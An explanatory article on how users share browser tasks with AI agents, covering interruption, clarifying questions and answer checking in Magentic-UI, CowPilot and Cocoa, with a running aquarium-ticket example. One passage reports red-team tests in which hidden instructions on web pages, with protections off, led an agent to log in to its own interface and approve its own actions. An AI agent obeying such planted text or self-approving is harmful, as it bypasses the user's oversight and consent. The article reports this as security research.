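# Sharing a task with a browser agent: interruption, clarifying questions and answer checking

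## What does it mean to share a browser task with an agent?

A browser agent is an AI system that reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates to carry out a user's request, such as comparing hotel prices, filling in a form or ordering groceries. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots like ChatGPT, chooses each step. The user can often watch the pages change and step in. These agents are now consumer software. In October, Rijo (2026) reported in *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages* that ChatGPT's Work mode can operate tabs a user already has open in Google's Chrome browser, including to download files and send messages.

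The agent works in a loop. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes the loop for the model behind Operator, the company's early browser agent. Software takes a screenshot and adds it to the model's input. The model writes out its reasoning about the next step, using the current screenshot and earlier screenshots and actions. Then it moves a virtual mouse or types on a virtual keyboard, and the loop starts again with a new screenshot. The loop stops when the model judges that the task is finished or that it needs something from the user. Other agents use the page's HTML instead of screenshots, or its accessibility tree, a structured list of buttons, fields and headings that browsers also supply to screen readers.

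*CowPilot* (Ou, Huq and colleagues, 2025) gives its research agent only nine actions: click, hover, type, scroll, go to an address, go to a tab, finish, finish with an answer, and declare failure. The paper defines the action at step *t* as a_t = π(t, o_t, a_0:t−1), where π is whoever is in control, o_t is what that party currently observes, and the last term is every action so far. The agent learns what the user wants only from the opening instruction and from what the user does or types along the way.

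A user's initial request may leave out details that a long task needs. In OpenAI's trials from January 2025, the model had to find a London concert hall for 150 people on a booking site. It succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts when the prompt gave exact hours and pointed to the site's filters, and in 3 of 10 with a looser version of the same request. Newer models need less help finding filters, but a stronger model doesn't obviously help when only the user knows the missing fact. If a product has sold out, the shop's website may list five substitutes without indicating which one this customer would accept.

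A browser agent's mistakes can also take effect before the user notices them. A chatbot user can ignore a bad paragraph, but a browser agent may already have sent the email. OpenAI's examples of possible errors range from a typo in a message to buying the wrong item to permanently deleting an important document.

### Interrupting, asking and checking

Co-tasking means that person and agent share control while the task is under way. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, use the word for three kinds of contact in their system, an open-source research prototype from Microsoft:

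- The user interrupts the agent, by pausing it, typing a new message or operating the browser directly.
- The agent asks the user for help, or for a decision that the request left open.
- The user checks the finished answer, by going back through the agent's steps or asking follow-up questions.

Interruption, clarifying questions and answer checking differ mainly in who has to notice that something is wrong. The user can interrupt only if they are looking at the right moment. The agent has to recognise its own uncertainty before it can ask a question, which may be harder, since an agent that has misread a request usually has no reason to think so. Answer checking relies on the user again, but only after the work is over and any purchase has gone through.

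Magentic-UI is a multi-agent assistant in which a lead agent, the orchestrator, can assign steps to the user or to other agents that browse, write code or handle files. Before work begins, the system shows the user a plan to edit and accept. This is called co-planning, which is separate from co-tasking. Mozannar and colleagues give the example of someone who wants a charger for a Surface laptop. The agent might reasonably plan to look on Amazon, but a user who believes that only Microsoft's site sells the official charger can correct the plan in a few seconds, before the agent spends several minutes searching Amazon.

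Users plan with an agent at the start in the hope of needing less contact later, but planning can't remove the need for it. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, point out that many of an agent's assumptions arise at decision points that nobody could have predicted from the plan.

Full autonomy is the other extreme, where the user types a request and receives a result with no contact in between. Mozannar and colleagues made Magentic-UI work this way for their automated tests by removing the user from the team and approving every action automatically, so autonomy and co-tasking can be two settings of one program. Microsoft Research's *Magentic-UI, an experimental human-centered web agent* warns that users of an autonomous agent may not know what it can do, what it is doing now, or whether they could stop it if something went wrong.

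Approval requests are similar to clarifying questions, but they come later. The agent asks a clarifying question to find out what the user wants, and makes an approval request to get permission for an action it has already chosen, such as paying.

### The aquarium question

A task that Microsoft researchers wrote for their user studies is a good running example. A family of two adults and two children, aged 5 and 2, expects to visit the Seattle Aquarium four times in a year, and the task is to work out how much annual passes would save them over daily tickets.

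On paper this is one subtraction:

saving = (cost of visit 1 + visit 2 + visit 3 + visit 4) − price of the pass

where each visit costs two adult tickets and one youth ticket. The younger child drops out of the sum. The Seattle Aquarium admits children aged 3 and under free, and a child who is 2 today will still be no older than 3 a year from now.

Every other term in the request also leaves a choice open. Ticket prices vary by date and rise with expected crowds. Booking at least two weeks ahead can save up to 20 percent, and a ticket bought on the day always costs more than one bought in advance. Washington residents have their own price if every adult in the party can show proof of living in the state. The pass also comes in different levels. According to the Seattle Aquarium's membership page, the family level covers one or two adults and up to six children, while the dual level covers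 two adults and, for $50 more, adds a free guest on each visit. The toddler gets in free anyway, so the five-year-old might be able to come as the guest.

The savings also depend on discounts. Seattle Aquarium's *Hours, Discounts, Groups* lists $5 tickets and a $50 family membership for Washington households on certain public benefits. For such a family, four visits cost 4 × 3 × $5 = $60, so the membership saves them $10. Most families would save a different amount, probably much more, since the aquarium advertises that a membership pays for itself in two visits. The agent can't tell from the request whether the family qualifies for the discount.

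The form of co-tasking affects when a user can step in. On the aquarium's site, for example, visitors have to tick a box to claim the resident price, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report that Magentic-UI consistently proceeded as if the user lived outside Washington. For the Seattle Children's Museum, which shows all its prices on one page, the same system consistently treated the user as a resident. The page layout seems to have determined which assumption the system made, though newer models may well behave differently. A Seattle parent would have to be watching to pause the agent, tick the box, and hand the browser back.

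Now suppose the agent finds the adult price but no youth price. It could keep searching, use an estimate, or ask the user whether an estimate will do. This is a good time to ask, because once the agent has calculated the total, the user can't tell from it whether the youth price was real or estimated.

That leaves the final figure for the user to check. The user can't tell from the number alone whether the agent counted four visits, whether it charged for the toddler, or which dates and pass it priced. To find out, the user has to open the trace (the record of the agent's plan, actions, explanations and screenshots) or look up the prices again, which is the work the agent was supposed to save.

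A wrong figure does little harm by itself, but it matters more if the family acts on it or lets the agent go on to buy something. The aquarium doesn't refund tickets or memberships on request, but it will put the value of a ticket toward a membership. A family that buys tickets too hastily can therefore still switch to a membership, but it may have no way to undo a hasty membership purchase.

### From mixed initiative to browser agents

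The idea of sharing control this way is much older than language models. In the 1990s, user interface researchers disagreed about whether to focus on software agents that would act on a user's behalf or on direct manipulation, meaning better tools with which people could do things themselves. Horvitz argued in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) for designs that combine the two, so that either the person or the software can take the next step.

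Horvitz's test case, LookOut, worked inside Microsoft's Outlook email program. When a message seemed to propose a meeting, LookOut either did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, depending on the expected benefits and drawbacks of each. Horvitz set out twelve principles, and three of them come close to describing co-tasking. Software should use dialogue to resolve important uncertainties, while considering the risk of bothering people needlessly. Users should be able to start and stop the automation easily. Designers should expect users to complete or refine what the software produces.

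Agents now do more between contacts with the user. LookOut did one job and left a draft appointment that the user could correct before saving, whereas a browser agent may take dozens of steps on other companies' websites before anyone checks its work.

Feng, August and colleagues (2024), in *Cocoa*, applied Horvitz's term to language-model agents, though in a document editor for scientists, not a browser. Their agent proposes a plan, the researcher assigns each step to the agent or to themselves, and either the plan or the results can change as the work goes on. They call the shared work co-execution. They also object to relying mainly on interruption for control, because it is reactive and makes the user keep track of the agent's errors. This objection seems right, and it applies fairly strongly to the browser systems that followed.

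CowPilot, a Chrome extension that appeared in January 2025, displays the agent's next action for up to five seconds and then carries it out unless the user objects. The user can reject the action, or can pause the agent, do a few steps by hand, and then resume it. In the same month, OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) announced a commercial agent that worked in a remote browser. Users could take over at any point, and the agent would hand control back when it got stuck. Magentic-UI, which came later in 2025, combined planning, interruption, questions and checking in one interface to a system of several agents.

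The vocabulary isn't quite settled. Mozannar and colleagues describe CowPilot as lacking co-tasking, while Ou and colleagues list joint execution among its features. Both descriptions are reasonable. A user who can pause the agent, click around and hand control back is surely sharing the task. But none of CowPilot's nine actions is a question to the user, so only the user can start an exchange.

Commercial browser agents change so quickly that a study of one can be out of date within a year, even if the problem it examined remains. OpenAI folded Operator into ChatGPT in July 2025. It later released its own browser, Atlas, and withdrew it after ten months, as Hale (2026) reported in *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year*. Some of the agent features moved to ChatGPT's desktop app and a Chrome extension, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Shutters Its Browser Amidst Major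 Changes* (2026).

### The price of contact

Each contact between agent and user may prevent an error but takes some of the user's attention. Mozannar and colleagues concede that involving a person again works against the point of automation. They hope that person and agent together will do the task well enough, with less effort than the person would spend alone. Whether that holds depends a great deal on the amount and timing of contact.

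A thorough agent could ask about the aquarium whether the family lives in Washington, when they plan to visit, how far ahead they book, whether they qualify for any discount, which kind of pass they have in mind, and what to do about the youth price. The task only requires one subtraction, and the parents could probably have looked up the prices in the time it takes to answer these six questions. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues expect that asking about every such decision would overburden people, though they stress that small choices can change the result. An agent that asks nothing takes up none of the family's time until it returns an answer, but that answer may be wrong for their circumstances.

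Watching an agent takes the user's attention for the whole run to catch a problem that may last a few seconds or never occur. Designers have no agreed default for how much an agent should involve the user. *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (Liang, Barik and colleagues, 2026) opens with an imagined designer, hired to build an ordering agent for a coffee shop, who can't decide whether it should check in often, do everything and summarise at the end, or do something in between.

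The aquarium example suggests that it would be a mistake to look for a single setting. The family can quickly say whether they live in Washington, and their answer affects every paid ticket in the total. If the agent asked which Tuesday in February they prefer, they would have to check a calendar, and their answer would probably change the total very little.

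## How does control pass between the agents and the user?

In Magentic-UI, the orchestrator can hand a step of the task to the user, just as it can to a browsing agent. The user can also take control at any time.

Mozannar and colleagues adapted the system from Magentic-One, an earlier Microsoft team of agents that worked without a user. The new version makes the user a member of the team. The orchestrator can call on:

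- WebSurfer, which operates a browser. It can click, type and scroll several times on a single request, and then it reports what it did, with a screenshot of the final page.
- Coder, which writes and runs Python or shell code. If the code fails, Coder can try up to three times to correct it.
- FileSurfer, which finds files, converts them (a PDF price list into text, for instance) and answers questions about them.
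- UserProxy, which stands for the person. Whatever the user types reaches the orchestrator as a message from UserProxy.

Developers can add more agents that connect to outside tools. The orchestrator chooses which agent to call next by reading a short, plain-English description of each one.

### The plan

Before any work starts, the orchestrator writes a plan: a list of steps, each with an agent's name, a title and some details. It can search the web or consult saved plans while it does this. For the aquarium task, a plan might look like this:

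| Agent name | Title | Details |
|---|---|---|
| WebSurfer | Find ticket prices | Open the Seattle Aquarium's website and record the adult and youth ticket prices. |
| WebSurfer | Find pass prices | Record the price of an annual pass for two adults and a five-year-old. |
| Coder | Calculate the saving | Multiply the cost of one visit by four and subtract the price of the pass. |

Mozannar and colleagues chose plain sentences for the plan so that people could read and edit it. A plan written as a Python program could express more, but fewer users would understand it. The plain-sentence format has no branches or parallel steps, so a parent who wants the agent to ask about residency whenever a site offers a resident price has to write that condition into the details and hope the model follows it.

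An accepted plan also gives the user fairly loose control. In Microsoft's tests from April and May 2025, the median plan had two steps on three of the four benchmarks, so one step could cover a lot of browsing. WebSurfer doesn't return control to the orchestrator between clicks, and the researchers often saw an agent do more within a step than the step's description called for.

### The execution loop

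Once the user accepts the plan, the orchestrator works through it in rounds. Each round goes as follows:

1. The orchestrator writes a progress record, which the paper calls a ledger. It notes whether the current step is complete and whether the plan needs changing, with a reason for each. It also names the next agent, writes an instruction for that agent, and summarises the information gathered so far.
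2. If the plan needs changing, the orchestrator drafts a new one, asks the user to approve it, and starts a new round.
3. If the plan still holds and the current step is complete, the orchestrator moves to the next step. If no steps remain, it writes the final answer and stops.
4. Otherwise it sends the instruction to the agent it named, waits for the reply, and starts a new round.

The orchestrator, a language model, judges when a step is complete. Few websites provide any independent sign of success. The WebGames benchmark does, because each of its 53 browser puzzles displays a password when solved. Magentic-UI replanned in 52.9 percent of those tasks, roughly its failure rate, because it wouldn't stop without the password. On an ordinary site, the orchestrator has to work out for itself when to stop, and it may stop too early.

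The loop also has no command for going back. Once the orchestrator marks a step complete, the only formal way to redo it in the published algorithm is to write a new plan and get the user's approval again. Four of the 12 people in Microsoft's user study asked for a way to change an earlier step and rerun the task from there.

### When the orchestrator calls on the user

A single paragraph describes the user as the person who set the task, and who shares WebSurfer's browser but can't write or run code. The orchestrator may ask the user to clarify the task, to help when it is stuck, or to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors. But it is instructed to "do your best to complete the task with other agents" before asking for help.

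A developer who wants the system to ask more questions can rewrite this paragraph without retraining any model. Mozannar and colleagues wanted to interrupt people as little as possible, and they say the rule allows questions only after other agents have failed. The paragraph's wording is a little looser because it applies that condition to requests for help but not clearly to requests for clarification. A language model could therefore apply it to both or only to requests for help.

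Waiting for a failure before asking the user makes sense with a CAPTCHA, because the agent can usually tell that it is stuck. It works badly for the resident price, because WebSurfer finds a price and the step looks complete, so no failure prompts a question.

An agent can also be slow to ask for help. On WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on 15 live websites, Magentic-UI's successful runs took a median of 114 seconds and its unsuccessful runs took a median of 237 seconds. Those runs had no user to ask, but they suggest that a struggling agent may keep trying for several minutes first.

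The researchers arrived at their wording by using the system informally. They had no ground truth for tuning it, meaning no examples that recorded the right moments to interrupt. Ground truth is available for other kinds of AI, such as a program that reads X-rays and can pass difficult ones to a doctor. If researchers know the true diagnoses, they can compare the program's answers with the doctor's and train the program to defer wherever the doctor does better.

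A browser task comes with a correct final answer at best, and no label records whether a question at the twelfth click, for example, would have been worth the user's time. To produce such a label, researchers would have to run the task twice from that click, once with the question and once without, on a website that might have changed between runs. They would also have to estimate the burden of the interruption, which surely differs from person to person. Mozannar and colleagues suggest simulated users, language models that play the person's part, as one possible way to choose the setting by measurement.

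### Pausing, taking over and handing back

The user doesn't have to wait for the orchestrator to hand over control. Magentic-UI runs its own browser in a container, a sealed-off environment on the user's computer. Its window shows the browser on the right and the agents' messages on the left, and it displays each action before the agent takes it.

The user can step in by pressing a pause button or clicking on the browser. Either action stops the agents, and a click also gives the user immediate control of the page. They can then click and type as they would in any browser. A notice shows that they are in control and includes a request to tell the agent about any changes they make.

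The reminder matters because a screenshot may show WebSurfer that a box is now ticked, but not why the user ticked it or whether the reason affects later steps. When the user sends a message, the team resumes, and the orchestrator takes the message into account in its next progress record. If the user fixes the page and sends only "continue", the agents have to guess the reason for the change.

When the orchestrator hands control to the user, the user works in the same browser as the agents. If WebSurfer encounters a CAPTCHA it can't solve, the system stops and shows a red marker beside the task in a side panel. The user can then reply in the chat or solve the CAPTCHA directly. People can therefore leave several tasks running and come back when one needs attention, provided they notice the marker.

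### The aquarium task in the loop

Suppose a Seattle parent accepts the three-step plan above. In the first round, the orchestrator records that step 1 is incomplete and sends WebSurfer to find the ticket prices. WebSurfer opens the site, leaves the resident box empty, and reports the general price. The orchestrator marks step 1 complete and moves on to the pass. Coder then does the subtraction correctly but with the wrong ticket price, and no agent has asked the family where they live.

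If the parent is watching during step 1, they can easily fix the problem by clicking on the browser, ticking the box, and typing that they live in Washington. The orchestrator then has a reason to keep step 1 open and send WebSurfer back for the new price.

A parent who notices only during step 3 has more to do. They can ask the agents to price the tickets again, which probably means approving a new plan, or look up the resident price themselves and type it in for Coder to use.

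A missing youth price might be handled differently, because WebSurfer would have a failure to report. The orchestrator would record step 1 as unfinished and might then try another page or send FileSurfer to a downloadable price list. If those attempts also failed, the description of the user would allow the orchestrator to ask whether an estimate will do. But it could also accept an estimate from WebSurfer and mark the step complete, and then the rule about failures would not apply.

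### Working in the user's own browser

CowPilot uses a single agent, with no orchestrator or plan. The agent proposes one action at a time in the user's own Chrome window, highlights the button or field it is about to use, and gives a short reason.

The biggest difference from Magentic-UI is how the agent finds out what the user did. When the user rejects an action, Huq and colleagues' extension starts recording the user's clicks, typing and scrolling on the page. The raw log includes stray mouse movements and a separate entry for each keystroke, so the extension sends it to a language model (GPT-4o in the 2025 version). The model merges the keystrokes, drops irrelevant events, and rewrites the rest as actions the agent itself can take. A tick in the resident box would become a click on that element, with a short description. When the user presses resume, the recording stops and the agent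 continues with its own actions and the user's in its history.

This spares the user from explaining, and it should work better than Magentic-UI's reminder for people who forget to send a message. But it captures only what the user did. The agent can learn that someone ticked the resident box, but it has to infer that the family lives in Washington and that this might also affect the price of the pass.

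The automatic log creates a privacy risk. Its format has fields for the full text a user types, the page's address and a screenshot, and the extension passes the log to an outside model. Someone who takes over to keep a card number from the agent might therefore send it anyway. Huq and colleagues acknowledge that tracking can expose sensitive information. They also warn that an agent could confirm a payment without the user's explicit consent, and this risk seems greater in a browser where the user is already signed in to shops and email. The log's detail is also useful to researchers. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) used CowPilot to collect examples of shared browsing, partly because people could install it in their usual browser.

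Magentic-UI's separate browser starts without the user's passwords, history or open accounts, so a confused or hijacked agent can do less damage. Mozannar and colleagues tested 24 attacks on it, including web pages with hidden instructions for the agent, and none succeeded against the default set-up. When they switched the protections off, hidden instructions could get the agent to log in to Magentic-UI's interface and approve its own actions. An agent that can reach the user's controls can impersonate the user, so the separation protects the handoff of control as well as the user's accounts.

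A takeover isn't private, even in a separate browser. Magentic-UI sends the model provider screenshots that include whatever the user has entered on a page. Mozannar and colleagues advise against logging in to websites through the agent, but this advice is hard to square with their own opening example, in which the system asks an employee to enter payment details for a shuttle booking.

The two designs also require different amounts of watching. CowPilot needs someone at the screen throughout, because the agent goes ahead if the user doesn't object within five seconds. Huq and colleagues regard this as a limitation and hope to identify the critical steps that need a person. Magentic-UI lets the user leave, but they can't catch the unticked box while they're away.

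### Assigning steps in advance

In Cocoa, the document editor for scientists, the researcher settles most handoffs before the work starts by assigning each step to the agent or to themselves. When the agent reaches one of the researcher's steps, it pauses and highlights the step in orange. The researcher might add a few papers they already know, which the agent then uses in the next step. A cautious user can instead run the plan one step at a time and inspect each result.

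This arrangement demands less of the user's attention because they know when their turn will come. It suits people who know in advance which steps they want to do themselves. Feng and colleagues interviewed nine doctoral students, who wanted help searching the literature but preferred to do the higher-level reasoning and synthesis themselves. In the aquarium task, a parent could likewise reserve the choice of pass, but they would probably not reserve a step for the resident box unless they already knew the site had one.

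Mozannar and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Cocoa couldn't hand control from the agent to the user during the work, or replan after the planning stage. The version that Feng and colleagues published in 2026 can do both to some extent. If a step fails, for instance because a search finds no papers, Cocoa alerts the researcher, who can finish the step or have the agent try again. If the researcher edits a step so that later ones no longer make sense, Cocoa replaces them. The researcher can also change a finished step and run it again, and the agent reruns the rest of the plan with the new result. The parent who notices the wrong ticket price during step 3 would want this last feature, but Magentic-UI's loop has no equivalent.

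In a lab study in late 2024, 16 researchers found Cocoa easier to steer than a chat assistant built on the same agent, and no harder to use. The chat assistant had no editable plan, so the study can't separate the effect of assigning steps in advance from the effect of seeing and editing a plan. Rerunning a step is also safer in Cocoa than on the web, because searching for papers twice does no harm, while a browser agent that reruns a checkout step may buy tickets twice.

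### How Magentic-UI had changed by 2026

In May 2026, Microsoft released MagenticLite, a successor to the system that Mozannar and colleagues measured. Their measurements may not carry over to the new design. Microsoft keeps the older version available separately for people who want to run it with the largest models.

Microsoft Research's *MagenticLite, MagenticBrain, Fara1.5* describes a smaller team of agents. MagenticBrain, a 14-billion-parameter model, now plans, writes code and delegates browser work to Fara1.5, whose recommended version has 9 billion parameters. Both are small enough that Microsoft hopes people will run them on their own computers.

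MagenticLite also plans one step at a time, which should help when a website differs from what the agent expected. It probably also leaves the user with less to correct before the work begins, so the user has to make more corrections by pausing the agent or taking over.

Fara1.5 also shortens the route from the browsing agent to the user. In the 2025 design, WebSurfer reported to the orchestrator, which decided whether to involve the user. Fara1.5 has a built-in action for asking the user for permission or a preference, so the model viewing the resident box could ask about it directly, if it recognises that the answer matters.

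Training now does part of what the paragraph about the user used to do. Behl, Shi and Mozannar write in *MagenticLite* that the process that produced Fara1.5's training data included a simulated user. This gives the model examples to learn from, but someone still had to decide which situations in them called for a question.

Deciding when an agent should call on the user becomes more important as agents get better at browsing. Behl and colleagues report that Fara1.5 completes about 65 percent of tasks on the Mind2Web benchmark, up from 35 percent for the previous model. If agents called on the user only after a failure, a more capable agent would do so less often, even if it made just as many assumptions about where the user lives without mentioning them.

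The user can take over at any moment. Microsoft also lists logins among the actions for which the agent pauses to get approval. In Behl and colleagues' demonstration, Shi asks the agent to email a document to a colleague and carries on with other work. The agent notifies Shi that it needs help with the login. Shi takes over the browser and logs in, and the agent then writes the email.

MagenticLite's browser runs in a virtual machine, which separates it from the rest of the computer. Screenshots of the mailbox can stay on that computer if the models run there too, but a user who connects the system to a model hosted elsewhere sends the screenshots to that host. In either case, the agent now has a browser that is logged in to Shi's email.

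## When and why do people interrupt an agent?

The researchers who built CowPilot have used it to record when people step in. Their dataset, CowCorpus, accompanies *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* and contains 400 browser tasks, 20 from each of 20 people. Ten of each person's tasks were standard tasks from the Mind2Web benchmark, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for no more than $2,000. Participants chose the other ten, 58 percent of which were searches for information. Others included buying a sweater and drafting a post.

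The agent used GPT-4o. The sessions probably took place around March 2025, since one participant asked for a meeting on Monday, March 17. The participants were 20 to 30 years old, and 18 of the 20 used AI a few times a day. They could attempt each task up to three times and choose which attempt to submit, so the collection may lack some of the worst runs, where people had the most reason to interrupt.

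On standard tasks, the agent took an average of 7.1 actions and the person took 1.6. On tasks people chose themselves, the averages were 6.1 and 0.9. People could have done less on their own tasks because those tasks were shorter, and because they may have picked things they expected the agent to manage.

The paper also gives a total of 1,476 human actions, which doesn't match these averages. Two hundred tasks at 1.6 actions each and 200 at 0.9 make about 500 human actions. The same calculation for agent actions gives 2,640, close to the stated total of 2,748. The paper's ratios of human to agent actions, about 22 percent on standard tasks and 16 percent on self-chosen ones, also fit a total near 500. With 1,476 human actions, the overall ratio would be 54 percent. About 500 is the better figure. The larger figure might include keystrokes and other raw events that CowPilot later merges, but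 that is a guess.

### Reasons for stepping in

Participants often stepped in because the agent had made a mistake or was stuck. In one case it chose a location filter from a menu before it had finished searching for the product. In others it repeated a useless action until the person broke the loop with a few clicks.

People also interrupted the agent over preferences, a category in which the researchers include two rather different cases. Sometimes the agent ignored a condition in the request, such as shoes "under $100", which looks more like an error. At other times the request didn't mention the preference. For example, people who asked for toothpaste often didn't name a brand until they saw the agent was about to choose the wrong one.

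The toothpaste case is harder to prevent because the user may not have thought about the brand until they saw the agent's choice. Similarly, a Seattle parent who doesn't know that the aquarium's price depends on residency could easily leave it out of the request.

Participants also intervened when the agent had trouble with drop-down menus, CAPTCHAs or pages that changed their layout, and when pages failed to load completely. After an earlier attempt at a task had failed, some participants knew where to expect trouble and took over before anything went wrong, particularly to avoid a mistake they couldn't undo.

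The researchers drew these reasons from participants' notes and comments and didn't count how often each occurred. Some of the website problems have probably become rarer since 2025 as agents have improved at browsing, but that improvement probably hasn't made missing preferences rarer.

### Four measures and four styles

The researchers describe each participant's habits with four numbers. They count consecutive human actions as one intervention. Suppose a parent and CowPilot price the aquarium visits in ten actions. The parent takes over for actions 4 and 5, to tick the resident box and pick a date, then hands back control. The parent also takes the final action, action 10.

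| Measure | Definition | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Interventions divided by all actions | 2 / 10 = 0.20 |
| Intensity | Human actions divided by agent actions | 3 / 7 = 0.43 |
| Position | Average place of the human actions in the task, where 1 is the end | (0.4 + 0.5 + 1.0) / 3 = 0.63 |
| Handback rate | Share of interventions after which the agent acts again | 1 / 2 = 0.50 |

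In the study, each number covers all of a person's tasks together. The researchers then sorted the participants into four groups with k-means, a standard method that puts similar cases together:

- Takeover users stepped in rarely and late, and then tended to finish the task themselves.
- Hands-on users stepped in often and did a lot each time. They handed control back some of the time.
- Hands-off users let the agent do nearly everything.
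- Collaborative users stepped in selectively and earlier than the others, and consistently gave control back.

These descriptions are useful, but they're weak evidence that people come in four types. K-means returns as many groups as the researcher requests, and there were only 20 people to group. The same person might well be hands-off when looking up the weather and hands-on when buying a flight.

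The measures also can't distinguish a user who is watching from one who is away. A parent who follows every step of the aquarium task and sees nothing wrong gets the same zeros as one who leaves the room. This matters most for the hands-off group, which had no interventions in the data the researchers prepared for their prediction experiments. They excluded the group, which left 1,498 steps. If they excluded no other steps, hands-off users accounted for more than two-fifths of the agent's actions. Perhaps the agent served these people well, but they may also have accepted mistakes that someone else would have corrected.

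### Predicting an interruption

If an agent could predict when its user would step in, it could pause at those moments and otherwise leave the user alone. The researchers trained models to make this prediction. Before each agent action, a model receives the task history, a screenshot, the page's accessibility tree and the agent's proposed action. It then outputs whether the agent should ask the user or continue.

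They fine-tuned two open models, Gemma 27B and LLaVA 8B, by training them further on 1,247 steps. They then tested the models on another 251 steps, including 37 where people had intervened. For comparison, they gave the same task to commercial models with instructions but no extra training.

Most steps pass without an intervention, so accuracy is a poor guide. A program that always answers "continue" is right on 214 of the 251 steps, or 85.3 percent. The researchers therefore also report F1, the harmonic mean of recall (the share of real interventions that the model detects) and precision (the share of its requests that match a real intervention). F1 is low if either rate is low. The counts below follow from the rates in the paper's appendix.

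| Method | Interventions caught, of 37 | False alarms | Step accuracy | F1 on interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 0 | 0.853 | 0 |
| Always ask | 37 | 214 | 0.147 | 0.257 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, instructions only | 12 | 55 | 0.681 | 0.231 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, instructions only | 16 | 59 | 0.681 | 0.286 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with two examples and written reasoning | 21 | 74 | 0.641 | 0.318 |
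| Gemma 27B, fine-tuned | 8 | 8 | 0.853 | 0.302 |

The tuned Gemma model makes eight correct requests and eight false alarms, so it is exactly as accurate as never asking. It misses the other 29 of the 37 interventions. Its F1 is 0.302, compared with 0.257 for asking at every step. Gemini scores 0.286 in the paper's main comparison, but 0.318 in the appendix, where it has two examples and time to reason.

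The paper's abstract reports a 61.4 to 63.4 percent improvement over the untuned models, but these figures are percentage points of step accuracy. Gemma rose from 0.239 to 0.853, and LLaVA from 0.183 to 0.817. Untuned Gemma answered "ask" almost every time, and untuned LLaVA's figures add up only if most of its answers were neither "ask" nor "continue". The training therefore seems to have taught the models mainly to answer in the right form and to choose "continue" more often. It is less clear how much they learned about when to ask.

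The test was also fairly easy in some respects. The researchers split the data by task attempt, so the same person, and even the same standard task, could appear in both the training and test data. Newer models may predict interventions better than those tested, which all date from 2025 or earlier.

A deeper problem is that the models learn from when people stepped in, which isn't always when they should have. If a parent overlooks the empty resident box, that step goes into the data as one where the agent was right to continue. A model that predicted interruptions perfectly would therefore ask no question at the steps where people tend to miss problems, and those may be the steps where a question would help most.

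### Scoring the timing

F1 treats a request one step early as no better than a request ten steps early. The researchers designed a timing score to separate them:

score = σ(c − 0.2 × Σd²) / σ(1)

Here c is 1 if the model asks at the step where the person intervened and 0 if it doesn't. Each d is the number of steps between a premature request and that intervention. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Dividing by σ(1), about 0.73, makes a perfect score equal 1.

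Suppose the parent steps in at action 6:

| When the model asks | Numerator | Score |
|---|---|---|
| At action 6 only | σ(1) | 1.00 |
| At actions 4 and 6 | σ(1 − 0.2 × 2²) = σ(0.2) | 0.75 |
| At action 5 only | σ(0 − 0.2 × 1²) = σ(−0.2) | 0.62 |
| At every action from 1 to 6 | σ(1 − 0.2 × 55) = σ(−10) | less than 0.001 |
| Never | σ(0) | 0.68 |

By this formula, a model that never asks scores better than one that asks a single step early, which can't be the intention. In the paper's results, never asking scores 0, so the researchers must have applied another rule that the paper doesn't state. They can't have scored every missed intervention as 0, because untuned LLaVA missed them all and still scored 0.017. Most likely they gave 0 only where a model made no request, so an early request would still earn partial credit.

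The tuned Gemma model has the best timing score, 0.303, but Claude 4 Sonnet reached 0.293 without training on the data. With 37 interventions in the test, a difference of 0.01 means very little. When Claude wrote out its reasoning first, its score fell to 0.164. The researchers suggest that stepping in is an intuitive reaction, and that requiring a model to give reasons first makes it respond too late. That might be right, but in a test this small, a few differently timed requests could probably produce much of the drop.

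Sun and Kok (2025), in *Toward Interactive Web Agents*, applied a different kind of model, a hidden Markov model, to the same problem. It infers from the agent's behaviour whether the agent is in a confident state and should carry on, or in one where it should pause for the user. They report more adaptive behaviour on simulated hotel bookings. Simulation avoids the problem of having few real interventions, but it leaves open whether real guests would want the agent to pause at those points.

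### The PlowPilot trial

The CowCorpus researchers also used their predictions in PlowPilot, a version of CowPilot that asks for the user's approval only where a model expects an intervention, instead of for every action. They invited all 20 participants back, and four came. Each did ten standard and ten self-chosen tasks again, with a version of LLaVA adjusted to their group's style.

People's ratings of PlowPilot were on average 26.5 percent higher than the earlier ratings of CowPilot. The six questions used a seven-point scale and covered topics such as effort, control and speed. The average rating for whether people had finished faster than they would have alone rose from 4.05 to 5.25. People also gave PlowPilot 5.75 for not interrupting them unnecessarily.

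The study design doesn't support the paper's claim that the gains came solely from the prediction model. The claim rests on the underlying agent being unchanged, but people weren't randomly assigned to a version, and everyone used PlowPilot second, after practising on 20 tasks. The four who returned may also have liked the first version more than the others did, and they knew they were trying something new.

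For speed, at least, the paper seems to compare four volunteers' new ratings with the earlier ratings of the full group of 20. The researchers say they used the same four people's earlier ratings, but the earlier speed average was 4.05, which 20 whole-number ratings can produce and four can't.

Even if the improvement is real, people might have liked PlowPilot simply because it stopped less often. The general version of the tuned LLaVA model caught only 8 of the 37 interventions in the earlier test, so it would seldom have asked at the right time. A fair test would add a version that pauses as often as PlowPilot but at random. If people liked the random version just as much, the timing would not have mattered. The trial would also need to record mistakes, because users may prefer an agent that stops less even when more of its errors get through.

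### Experienced users of a coding agent

A study of twenty people over an hour or so can't show how habits change with practice. The best evidence on that comes from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analyses how people use Claude Code, its coding agent. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user switched on automatic approval.

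People with fewer than 50 sessions had all of the agent's actions approved automatically in about 20 percent of them. By 750 sessions, the share had passed 40 percent. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5 percent of turns among people with around 10 sessions to around 9 percent among more experienced users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, with a median of about 45 seconds, so these rates aren't comparable with CowCorpus's rates per action.

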